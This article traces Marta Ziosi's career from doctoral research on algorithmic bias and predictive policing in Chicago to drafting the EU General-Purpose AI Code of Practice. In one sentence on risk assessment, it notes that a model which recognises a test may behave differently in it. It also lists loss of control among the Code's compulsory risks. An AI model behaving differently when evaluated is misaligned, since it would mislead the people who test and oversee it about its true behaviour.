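# Marta Ziosi: career and research, from algorithmic bias to frontier AI standards

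## Education, early policy work and AI for People

Marta Ziosi is an AI policy researcher at the University of Oxford. Her staff biography at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives her title as Lead of AI Best Practices. Before joining the initiative, she earned a doctorate on algorithmic bias at the Oxford Internet Institute. In 2024 and 2025 she was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. She also founded a small nonprofit, AI for People.

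Ziosi's doctoral research dealt with software that does a single job, such as a tool for predicting crime in Chicago. Her later work deals with rules for the most capable AI models, which do many jobs. Assessing how much of the first subject carries over to the second in her publications requires a few concepts.

Algorithmic bias means that an algorithm systematically treats people differently, or performs differently for them, depending on their social group, such as their race, gender or class. Suppose a program that screens job applicants wrongly rejects 10 percent of the qualified men and 30 percent of the qualified women. Its overall accuracy may look good, and the bias shows up only when someone calculates the error rate for each group. Often the cause is in the data, because a program that learns from past hiring decisions tends to repeat any unfairness in them. Algorithmic fairness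 is the research field that defines, measures and tries to reduce such differences.

That check is easy to describe because the screening program has one output. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A single model, such as one behind a chatbot, may draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question. There is therefore no single error rate to break down by group, and someone first has to decide which uses and harms to test for. Frontier AI is a narrower term for the most capable general-purpose systems, whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping an attacker break into computer networks. Ziosi's Oxford biography uses "frontier AI", while her speaker profile at the AI Standards Hub uses "General Purpose AI".

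A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. Some standards fix the dimensions of an object, such as a sheet of paper or a plug. Others cover how an organisation works. These include risk management standards, the kind relevant here, which are agreed through a recognised standards body and set out how an organisation should identify, assess and reduce risks. The best known is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization. Companies normally follow standards by choice, but a law can impose a broad duty and leave the detail to a standard. Whoever writes the standard then decides much of what the law requires in practice.

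### Education

Ziosi took a BSc in Mathematics and Philosophy at University College Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and spent a semester at the University of California, Berkeley. According to an earlier biography, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Marta Ziosi*, that semester developed her interest in questions involving both technology and the social sciences. She also took an MSc in Philosophy and Public Policy at the London School of Economics. Her current Oxford biography adds an executive degree in Chinese Language and Culture for Business from the same school.

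Neither biography dates these degrees. The BSc and the MSc presumably came before October 2020, when the doctorate began, but the executive degree could have come later. The combination of degrees suits someone who went on to study fairness, because measures of fairness are mathematical formulas that can conflict with one another, and choosing among them is a matter for moral philosophy and public policy.

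### Policy posts

Ziosi's biographies list four policy posts, at DG CNECT, the Berkman Klein Center, The Future Society and CEIMIA, but give little detail about what she did in them. The only job description comes from the Oxford Internet Institute, which says she was an "AI Policy researcher" at the first three. Neither Oxford biography gives dates or projects for any of the four. The job description is also loose, since the same sentence counts DG CNECT, a government department, among "non-profits".

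DG CNECT is the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. Its AI directorate develops policy on AI and semiconductors, including the AI Act and the Chips Act, according to ISES Global's profile *Lucilla Sioli*. Sioli, who ran the directorate, later became head of the Commission's AI Office, which is also part of DG CNECT, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Lucilla Sioli*. The AI Office went on to organise the drafting of the Code of Practice, for which Ziosi, who had already worked in DG CNECT, returned as an outside expert. It is not known whether her earlier work there involved the AI Act or the AI directorate.

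The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society is a research centre at Harvard University. Its *Media, Democracy, & Public Discourse* describes one strand of its work, in which staff do research, build tools and bring together people of differing viewpoints to study how the public communicates online. The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Its international programme deals with bodies such as the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO, and runs a forum called the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, according to The Future Society's *Niki Iliadis*.

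CEIMIA is the Montreal International Center of Expertise in Artificial Intelligence. Mitacs, a Canadian research organisation, describes it as an international nonprofit that promotes the development and responsible use of AI. CEIMIA's *Team and careers* lists a manager for the Montreal hub of the "GPAI Network of Centres". GPAI here stands for the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of governments, not general-purpose AI, which EU documents abbreviate the same way.

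The CEIMIA post may date from Ziosi's doctoral years. The Oxford Internet Institute biography, which describes Ziosi as a doctoral student, omits the post. The podcast page for Computer Says Maybe's *What the FAccT?* lists it and refers to autumn 2024 as in the future, so Ziosi had taken up the post by then. Dating it after 2020 is a guess. The older biography introduces its list of employers with "such as", so the list may not be complete, and it also omits the executive degree. Ziosi may simply have written a shorter biography then.

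### AI for People

AI for People is an international nonprofit association with its headquarters in Bologna, Italy. It is easily confused with AI for the People, a US nonprofit founded by Mutale Nkonde, and with AI4People, a research and policy project. EISMD says the philosopher Luciano Floridi and several others launched AI4People in February 2018 to shape the European debate on AI ethics. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI for the People* (2025) is a directory entry that uses the US nonprofit's name but gives the web address, Bologna headquarters and mission of Ziosi's association.

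The founding date is uncertain. The biographies call Ziosi the founder and name no co-founder. The earliest dated activity is a free online coding class for beginners in March 2020, recorded in the career diary of Philipp Wicke, a computational linguist who taught it. Some of the people involved had worked together earlier. The CV of the computer scientist Vincenzo Lomonaco, Lomonaco (2024), lists a four-page paper from 2018 on using a swarm of drones for search and rescue at sea. Its five authors included Lomonaco, Ziosi and Angelo Trotta, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna. They presented it at a workshop on AI for social good at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. This does not prove the association existed in 2018, but the three later ran much of its academic work.

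AI for People's stated mission is to put technology at the service of people, "rather than vice versa". On its fundraising page, the association promised hackathons, workshops and lectures where people from different backgrounds could work out how to use AI for a positive social impact. It sought €3,000 to pay for an accountant, registration, bank fees and basic tools, and the page shows €2,992.61 raised, including €50 from Trotta. One donor praised the coding classes for going step by step and leaving time for questions. In August 2020 the association held its first workshop, where Wicke led a hands-on exercise in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

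From 2021 the association turned towards academic publishing. Ziosi, Trotta and Lomonaco edited a special issue of the journal *AI & Society* titled "AI for People", and the association offered €200 for the best paper. The call for papers, AI & Society's *AI4P*, described a gap between civil society and technical experts "in knowledge, in action and in tools for change". It invited techniques that put a principle such as fairness into practice, and conceptual work that criticised or developed the principles themselves. It said that an algorithm's conclusions can be only as reliable and neutral as the data behind them, and that an action may be discriminatory if it falls disproportionately on one group. By that second standard, a program can be discriminatory even if nobody intended harm and it is never given a person's race or gender.

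Two years later, the three editors summed up the issue in *The future of ethics in AI* (Trotta, Ziosi and Lomonaco, 2023), a three-page editorial that mostly surveys the contributions, which ranged from explainable AI to age discrimination. Two passages are relevant to Ziosi's later work. The editors highlighted a principle of fairness, proposed in the health care papers, that takes account of the social setting in which people use an algorithm. They also called for "a common framework of principles and standards" to secure accountability, fairness and transparency, but did not say who should write the standards, what they should require or how anyone would check compliance. Because three people signed the editorial, it is weak evidence of Ziosi's own thinking, though she did put her name to a call for standards before she moved to frontier AI.

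The association's largest undertaking was a conference series. The first International Conference on AI for People ran from 20 to 24 November 2021. It was online, free to attend and intended to bring academics and the general public into the same discussion (LF AI & Data Foundation, 2021). EurAI, the European AI association, sponsored the event, which had a separate track of talks and workshops for people without a technical background (EurAI, *AI for People Conference (AI4P)*). Ziosi was one of four general chairs, with Wicke, Trotta and João Miguel Cunha of the University of Coimbra. The call for papers, which Trotta circulated a few weeks beforehand, announced four keynote speakers, including Priya Donti of Climate Change AI, Sneha Revanur of the youth group Encode Justice and Nicolas Miailhe, president of The Future Society, where Ziosi had worked (Trotta, 2021, *CFP Extended Deadline*).

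The theme was sustainable AI, which Trotta defined as a movement for ecological integrity and social justice across the whole life cycle of AI systems. The definition was broad enough to include papers on bias as well as energy use. Ziosi co-wrote one of the papers, *Sustainable Artificial Intelligence through Continual Learning* (Cossu, Ziosi and Lomonaco, 2021), which proposed continual learning as a route to sustainable AI. In continual learning, a model keeps learning from new data after its first training. Lomonaco noted in the summary of a doctoral thesis on the subject that ordinary models perform poorly on data that differ even slightly from their training data. The usual remedy is to train them again, and a model that could adapt to such changes would need less retraining. The technical side was Lomonaco's field, and the paper is fairly far from Ziosi's doctoral research on bias.

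The second conference met in Bologna from 24 to 26 November 2023. MCML's *CFP* (2023), a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, names AI for People as the organiser. The theme was "Democratizing AI". In the call for papers, reproduced in MyHuiban's *EAI CAIP 2023* (2023), the organisers observed that the meaning of "democratization" varies from "increased access" to "increased agency", and that it is unclear whether democratization is desirable at all. A company that offers a free chatbot, for example, widens access to it without giving users any say over how the company designs or deploys it. The call also pointed to open-source software and to the unrecognised labour of the people who work behind AI systems. By asking who gets to make decisions about AI, the association had moved from ethical principles closer to policy.

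The proceedings came out in 2024 as *AI for People, Democratizing AI*, with Ziosi as first-named editor. Ziosi, Sartor and colleagues published 11 of the 27 papers submitted, grouped into sessions on ethical AI and innovation, democratization and governance, AI in society and legal aspects, and data privacy and technology ethics.

That volume is the association's latest known output, and the association has probably been dormant, or close to it, since then. Wicke's diary, which runs to May 2026 and records even minor reviewing jobs, has no entry for AI for People after the Bologna conference, though Wicke may have stepped back while others carried on. The Datasphere Initiative still listed the organisation in April 2025, and Ziosi's Oxford biography still describes her as its founder, but neither is evidence of activity.

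## Doctoral research at the Oxford Internet Institute, 2020 to 2024

Ziosi began a doctorate in October 2020 at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society. From October 2022 she also worked there as a research assistant. The institute lists both positions as ending in December 2024, but the Computer Says Maybe podcast page, from before autumn 2024, already describes her as a postdoctoral researcher, so she may have finished her thesis some months earlier. Neither her institute profile nor her own account of the research gives the thesis title or her supervisors' names.

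That account is a blog post for the University of Ottawa, which she describes as "broadly based on my PhD". In *Rethinking algorithmic bias*, Ziosi proposes that when a prediction tool performs worse for one social group, the difference can be used as evidence of inequality in society. The usual response is to treat it as a technical fault and remove it. Suppose a credit scoring tool overestimates the risk that borrowers from marginalised communities will default. An engineer could adjust the scores, but Ziosi would also ask what produced them. The answer might include redlining, US lenders' practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones. A government could then act on the cause, for instance by strengthening its rules against lending discrimination.

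Ziosi credits earlier scholars with the premise that algorithms reflect past injustice. She asked what a policymaker could do with it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Bias as Evidence* describes a first project, from February 2022 to January 2023, on how, "if at all", bias in risk-assessment tools could inform policy on credit, health and decisions about defendants awaiting trial. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, funded the project.

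### What fairness measures leave out

Ziosi contrasts her approach with two standard measures of fairness. Statistical parity requires that a tool give the favourable result to the same share of each group. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in each group, so that in each one, 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent risk of default do default.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and its tool rates each person's risk of default at either 10 or 60 percent. 80 people in group A and 40 in group B get the low score, and the rest get the high one. If the scores are accurate for both groups, the tool is calibrated, and 20 people in group A and 40 in group B will default. But if the lender approves only people with the low score, it accepts 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, which violates statistical parity.

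The lender could instead approve 60 people from each group by turning away 20 low-risk applicants in group A and accepting 20 high-risk ones in group B. About 6 approved borrowers in group A would then default, compared with 16 in group B, so approval would no longer indicate the same level of risk in both groups. Such conflicts are common. *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, a London School of Economics thesis, proves that three of the most popular fairness criteria are pairwise incompatible.

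Ziosi considers these measures valuable, but she objects that neither explains why twice as many people default in group B, and the lender can satisfy either one without changing that disparity.

### A method for finding the causes

Ziosi first sketched the argument alone in a NeurIPS workshop poster, *Towards a genealogical approach to explaining algorithmic bias*. She then worked with David Watson, of the informatics department at King's College London, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi to look for technical tools that could help with the explanation. In *A Genealogical Approach to Algorithmic Bias* (2024), they use "genealogical" to mean explaining a bias by the many conditions that made it possible rather than by a single cause. In one of their examples, segregation in US cities restricted residents' access to credit, insurance and education. Poverty and missed payments followed, so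 a lender that now uses postcodes to predict default will mark the same residents as bad risks.

The tools come from explainable AI, a field that tries to show why a model produced a given output. Many of them use Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a result among the inputs that contributed to it. Say a model predicts a 20 percent risk of default when it has neither an applicant's income nor their postcode, 30 percent with income alone, 40 percent with postcode alone and 44 percent with both. Income adds 10 points if the model receives it first and 4 if it receives it second, an average of 7. Postcode adds 20 or 14, an average of 17. Together they account for the full 24-point rise. The large value for postcode is a reason to look into the history of the neighbourhoods involved, though it cannot show what happened there. The three authors therefore describe the results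 of these methods as evidence, "note, not proof".

They sort the methods by the questions each can answer, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Observational methods show whether race, for example, is associated with a tool's results. Interventional methods estimate what would happen if someone changed an input, and they require the user to supply a causal diagram. If the diagram shows intensive policing as a cause of repeat arrests, a city could consider reducing that policing. Counterfactual methods assess whether a particular applicant would have got a different answer had their race been different, which matters to someone who wants a decision reversed.

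Ziosi and her co-authors also criticise these methods, drawing on the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Many of the methods treat race as a separate trait that can change while everything else about a person stays the same. Comparing people this way is unrealistic because in a segregated city, race has already affected a person's address, schooling and income. Two people who disagree about why crime happens will also draw different causal diagrams, and can reach different conclusions from the same data. Ziosi's next study examined this kind of disagreement among people in Chicago.

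### The Chicago study

In November 2023 the Dieter Schwarz Foundation funded a second year of work. In the Oxford Internet Institute's award notice, *Dieter Schwarz Foundation* (2023), Ziosi said she would examine how evidence of uneven policing "could serve marginalized communities against over-policing" in Chicago. She wrote the paper with Dasha Pruss, a philosopher of science then at Harvard, and they presented it in June 2024 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness.

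Its subject is a crime prediction algorithm that Victor Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published in 2022. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024), the algorithm learns from the city's records of violent and property crime and forecasts where and when more will occur. It links many local estimators into a network, so that past events in one area can help predict events in another. Rotaru and colleagues modelled arrests separately to compare how police responded to crime in different neighbourhoods. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose there too, while arrests in poorer areas fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers called this uneven policing of neighbourhoods "enforcement bias". They attributed it to under-resourced police giving priority to wealthier districts, and suggested reallocating patrols according to need.

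This finding appears to show too little police response in poor areas, whereas Ziosi's project set out to help communities challenge excessive policing. Ziosi and Pruss point out that "overpoliced" meant different things to different people. The developers saw a heavy police presence as an advantage of wealthy areas, while interviewees from community organisations and the public sector mostly used the word for poorer areas with more crime.

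The two researchers approached 62 people, and 18 agreed to be interviewed. Seven interviewees came from community organisations, four of them from groups that help people returning from prison. Six were researchers, including one of the tool's developers. The other five worked in or with the public sector, including two police officers. Ziosi conducted all the interviews, which lasted 39 minutes on average. She asked each person what bias meant to them, why it existed and what an ideal solution would look like. She and Pruss then coded the transcripts and compared them with policy documents. They grouped the answers into six uses of the evidence, adapting a scheme that the data scholar Catherine D'Ignazio had devised for activists who document the killing of women.

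The arrest finding can serve all six, though this is partly an extrapolation because many interviewees were speaking about policing in general. Someone who wants to *reform* the police can read it as evidence that poorer areas get too little protection for the crime they suffer, so the city should send more patrols there. Three of the researchers saw the problem roughly this way, and one argued that "police presence alone deters crime". The developer was among the three but did not want police to use the tool directly to allocate patrols.

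*Reaffirming* existing policing leads to much the same policy, but starts from the opposite diagnosis. One officer denied that the algorithm was biased. He said that offenders and victims in high-crime areas were nearly all Black or Brown, and that police were there because "the data says that's where we need to be". On that view, a fall in arrests while crime stays steady is a reason for more officers and better software.

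People who reject the tool can cite the same result as a sign that police records reflect police choices and should not be used to make predictions. A participant who had been through the criminal justice system said the tool "just cannot be neutral". A researcher described officers in several states who had recorded Latino people as white to hide discrimination. Rotaru and colleagues had themselves conceded that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls" could reliably remove the biases in crime reports.

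To *reveal* is to use the data to examine the police. The gap in arrests is treated as information about how officers behave, and the next step is to collect more of it. One research group had used freedom of information requests to publish a dataset on police misconduct in Chicago. It had also worked with victims of police violence to build a simple program that sorted complaints, which revealed patterns of abuse across the force that the official categories had hidden.

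Other community workers wanted to *reframe* the problem. They traced crime to segregation and a long lack of investment, and one compared the justice system to a hospital that has only an emergency room. To *repair* is to address those causes through restorative justice and spending on the neighbourhoods. A city could respond to the arrest gap this way without adding patrols.

This result is awkward for the thesis, because if each group finds support in the evidence for what it already wanted, the evidence is not changing many minds. Some interviewees doubted that it could. One academic said that nobody needed an algorithm "to reach these same conclusions", and that the method was hard to follow even with a PhD. The police officer who defended the data could not follow it either, but took this as a sign that "smarter minds" had built the tool. Ziosi accepts that a person's social position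 affects what they take bias to show, and concludes that policymakers must allow for this. She had started by asking what bias is evidence of, and after Chicago she was also asking whose reading of the evidence should count.

### Whose reading should count

Ziosi and Pruss answer that the interests and experience of communities affected by incarceration should come first. They rely on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position shapes what they can know, and that marginalised people are often better placed to notice injustice. They argue that a response centred on these communities would rule out predictive policing.

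Several of their own interviews complicate this. A senior researcher said that people in high-crime neighbourhoods ask for more police, and that these places are "both over- and under-policed at the same time". A police officer claimed to speak for a "silent majority" of residents who wanted officers there. Both are outsiders with their own views, so their statements are weak evidence of what residents think. But a member of a community organisation reported that many older Black residents were asking for more police, explaining that "it's the only tool they know".

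That explanation may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with standpoint theory, because it credits residents' experience when they oppose the police and discounts it when they want more police. People affected by incarceration and people affected by crime often live on the same street, or are the same people, and they do not all agree. The study cannot show what most of them want, because Ziosi and Pruss interviewed staff of organisations rather than a cross-section of residents, and included only two people who had been through the criminal justice system. A survey of the neighbourhoods would have been a better test.

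The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers found many participants through referrals, and people tend to refer others they know. Fewer than a third of those approached took part. One interviewee who works with former prisoners refused to refer anyone because academics had often exploited the community. Only eight of the 18 participants had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm. No police force had deployed it, so nobody could describe its effects. Ziosi and Pruss do not report how often each of the six uses came up, so readers cannot tell which were common.

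The two authors state in the paper that they do not support the development of this or similar tools "in any form". Pruss had worked with Against Carceral Tech, a group campaigning to ban predictive policing in Pittsburgh, according to Computer Says Maybe. Both researchers are open about how their background may have shaped the interviews, and they include plenty of quotations that count against their position. The interviews support the modest conclusion that officials should ask the people affected before deciding what a disparity means, but the claim that predictive policing should not exist depends much more on the authors' political and philosophical commitments.

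It is unclear how much influence the paper has had, but later research lends some support to its premise. *Bias in AI systems*, by Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, combines mathematical definitions of bias with accounts of its social origins. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study, professionals in four domains described automated tools that reproduce old inequities in who gets jobs, support or attention from the authorities. Neither work tests the Chicago findings or the case for putting affected communities first.

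### Cities, liability and language models

Ziosi wrote on other subjects during the doctorate, often with Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, another Oxford philosopher of technology. *Smart cities* (Ziosi, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the ethical debate about cities that use networked sensors and data to run their services. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, divides the debate into four dimensions. Network infrastructure covers concerns about surveillance, privacy and data ownership. "Post-political governance" covers the tension between public and private decision-making, and the worry that cities will treat political choices as technical ones. Social inclusion covers citizen participation and discrimination. Sustainability covers the environment, which a city may want to protect but may also use for strategic ends. The Chicago algorithm would raise concerns under at least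 the first three.

Ziosi also wrote *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD): Bridging Information Gaps* (2023) with Floridi, Taddeo, Mökander and two others. It appeared in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*. The proposed directive concerned civil claims for harm involving AI. The "information gaps" are presumably between a person who has suffered harm and a company that knows how its own system works.

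Ziosi began researching standards at the end of her doctorate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy* lists a project of hers on fairness standards for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The International Organization for Standardization funded it from December 2023 to December 2024, overlapping with her move to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fairness standards for large language models*, the researchers planned to map how standards were being used against bias in these models, find the gaps and work out how international standards bodies should fill them. The harms they considered included negative stereotypes and the loss of marginalised worldviews, which are harder to count than arrests. A fairness standard also depends on some agreement about what counts as fair, and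 in Chicago 18 people had disagreed about what one algorithm's bias meant.

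## Joining the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and drafting the EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a research programme at the Oxford Martin School, a part of the University of Oxford that runs projects on global problems. It aims to anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers regulate it, according to the school's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023). Robert Trager, who studies international relations, leads it with Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher. Some of its work is technical, such as research on whether mechanisms built into computer chips could help verify what AI developers are doing. In March 2025 the university received a four-year grant of about $5.4 million to expand this technical work, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025).

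Ziosi joined the Initiative as a postdoctoral researcher in 2024, probably by the summer. Her positions at the Oxford Internet Institute officially ran until December, but by July she was the first-named author of a report for the Initiative. When the European Commission announced the Code's drafters that autumn, it described her as a postdoctoral researcher at the Initiative and referred to her PhD in the past tense. A University of Oxford events page, *Nikki Sun*, lists "Dr Marta Ziosi (Oxford Martin School)" as a speaker on 16 October. The December date may mark the end of her paid work at the institute, since the project on fairness standards for language models finished that month.

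The July report, *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), summarises a small expert workshop on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The workshop was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Participants suggested that the institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate the work of outside organisations. They also discussed how the institutes should work with regulators, handle classified material and share information across borders. Because the eight authors were reporting other people's suggestions, the report is poor evidence of what Ziosi herself thought. It does show that she was working on standards and model testing before the Code, and it lists a unit of the EU's AI Office among the bodies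 that play a similar role to the institutes.

That August, she and many others also wrote a report on how countries could reach scientific agreement about AI's risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which published it, noted that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

### The law behind the Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. Article 56 provides for a code of practice to supply that kind of detail.

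The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, with some exemptions from the transparency rules for open-source models. The third, Safety and Security, includes the work of Ziosi's group and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4.

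The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The Code's drafters later relied on the first condition to remove discrimination from the main list of risks, while their critics pointed to the definition's mention of fundamental rights.

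### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office invited experts to apply and chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. It looked for expertise, independence (including no financial interests), and a balance of gender and geography. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, civil society, universities and elsewhere attended the online opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs and vice-chairs led the meetings, held workshops with AI companies and turned comments into successive drafts. The AI Office gave them organisational support and legal advice.

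Ziosi was a vice-chair of Working Group 2, on "risk identification and assessment, including evaluations". Its chair was Matthias Samwald, an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna who works on AI for science and medicine. The other vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, had helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's technical research team.

All thirteen chairs and vice-chairs put their names to each draft, and no known source records who wrote which passage or how they settled disagreements, so the choices described below are attributed to the drafters as a group. The field was small, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), which announced Ziosi's appointment, also reported that an Initiative affiliate, Leonie Koessler, had been seconded to the AI Office to work on general-purpose AI.

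### From the first draft to the final text

The drafters began in October 2024 and published the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) the next month. It asked companies to identify a model's systemic risks, work out how the model could cause them, and sort its dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, at least one of which had to be intolerable without safeguards. Much was still undecided, and the drafters asked readers what the tiers should be and whether "severity" was the right word when risk also depends on probability.

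The drafters received 354 responses and published the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December. Companies could now define their tiers by a model's capabilities, by harmful scenarios or by the harm they expected. They also proposed numerical indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 percent. Such an indicator is easy to check, but a company could meet the target with badly chosen tiers.

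The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, no longer included the indicators and relied more on reporting instead. It also set out more clearly how a company should decide whether a risk was acceptable. The company had to write down its criteria in advance and compare the results of its analysis with them. The final text was due by 2 May but did not appear until July.

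### How a company assesses a systemic risk

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), who runs the risk management organisation SaferAI, goes through the final text step by step and calls the Code "a major success". Campos had co-written the safety institutes report with Ziosi, so this is a friendly account.

A company starts by identifying the risks, four of which are compulsory: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks and describe how the harm might happen. If the company is about to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws, one scenario might be that a criminal gang with no expert hackers uses it to shut down several hospitals. According to Campos, companies had previously picked their own risks and rarely published such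 scenarios, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether their safety thresholds were sensible.

Next the company analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as how many gangs of this kind exist and how well hospitals protect themselves. It tests whether the model can carry out the steps of an attack, works out the scenario in more detail and estimates the risk. The estimate can be a range, such as Campos's example of a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone will misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and updates the analysis if necessary.

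These estimates will often be rough because there are few past disasters to base them on. The tests can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The drafters tried to deal with some of these problems by setting quality standards for evaluations. The third draft required results to be as accurate as possible in the test itself, to hold up outside it and to be reproducible by other researchers.

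Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable by checking its analysis against the criteria in its Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a frontier safety framework. If the hospital scenario is too likely, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before moving forward. In Campos's reading, this would rule out a provision in Anthropic's policy at the time that allowed stopgap measures when a model reached a threshold before the planned safeguards were ready.

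However, the company writes its own criteria. A company with a high tolerance for risk could set lenient ones, follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The main check is the AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model and can challenge both.

### What happened to discrimination

The first draft listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination". The last included algorithmic bias, the subject of Ziosi's doctorate, but the drafters described it only as illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. They asked for advice on how to decide whether a risk was systemic.

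The second draft kept discrimination on its list of systemic risks but defined it more narrowly. The definition covered discrimination that resulted from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse, and it did not apply to lawful speech or art. As examples, the drafters said that many organisations might use a biased model to make important decisions about people, or that developers might build many products on one model and pass its bias on to all of them. The AI Office warned that the whole list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" is a legal term that must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

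In the third draft, the drafters took discrimination off the main list. They moved "risk to non-discrimination" to a second list, which gave examples of risks for companies to consider when looking for additional systemic risks. They explained that they had limited the main list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said some of the risks they removed were serious but were better dealt with by other laws, including the AI Act's rules for AI systems and the EU's data protection law.

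This makes some sense because discrimination does not depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models, while helping a novice make a biological weapon might. Even a simple hiring program can discriminate against thousands of women. The AI Act also has separate rules for AI systems, such as a hiring product built on a general-purpose model.

Civil society groups objected strongly. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, pointed out that Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised the drafters for a narrow reading that required high-impact capabilities to cause the risk. The European Commission's own explanation of the law, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), partly supports this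 objection. It lists "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" among the ways systemic risks can appear.

In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations disputed the argument about other laws. They said that providers must assess all systemic risks, even when someone else has a legal duty to deal with the same ones, and that leaving risks off the list could mislead companies about what the Act requires. Politicians who had negotiated the Act also complained to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they wrote that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement.

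It is harder to tell what companies wanted. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, commented on the first draft's list of systemic risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) welcomed the draft as an important step towards transparency and accountability. The drafters did not say whether any company had asked them to remove discrimination from the list.

The drafters' reading fits the wording of the definition better, but their second draft contains a good argument against making bias testing optional. If a hundred products inherit the same bias from one model, a hundred companies may each have to discover it, when the provider could have looked for it once. A general-purpose model has no single error rate to check, which is a reason to limit what providers must test, but perhaps a weaker reason to make all testing for bias optional.

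Discrimination did not return to the main list despite the criticism, and the final text has the same four compulsory risks as the third draft. The third draft still included "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk, and it counted exploiting people because of protected characteristics as harmful manipulation. No known source records what Ziosi argued in these discussions, so it would be a guess to infer from her doctoral work that she defended the original entry.

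### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed up to the Code's rules on safety and security, according to Campos. Meta did not sign. The European Commission's list of signatories (2025) also includes lesser-known names such as Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions. In August 2025 the Commission judged that the Code "adequately covers the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55, as quoted by the compliance company Dastra. Companies can therefore use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though signing does not conclusively prove that they comply. The legal scholar Rosa Maria Torraco, in *Taming systemic risk*, considers the Code almost binding in practice.

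Meta still has to follow the Act itself, whose obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office was to start enforcing them in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for existing ones. Campos expected the Office to proceed gradually and to try persuasion before fines.

Ziosi does not seem to have given a published interview about the drafting. She has returned to the Code in research, as one of 17 co-authors of *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026). The paper examines how to establish what counts as the "state of the art" in managing risk, which the Code requires companies to keep to. The term matters because the Code often sets a goal without prescribing a method, so a company's duties can grow as methods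 improve.

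## Research on risk management standards for frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

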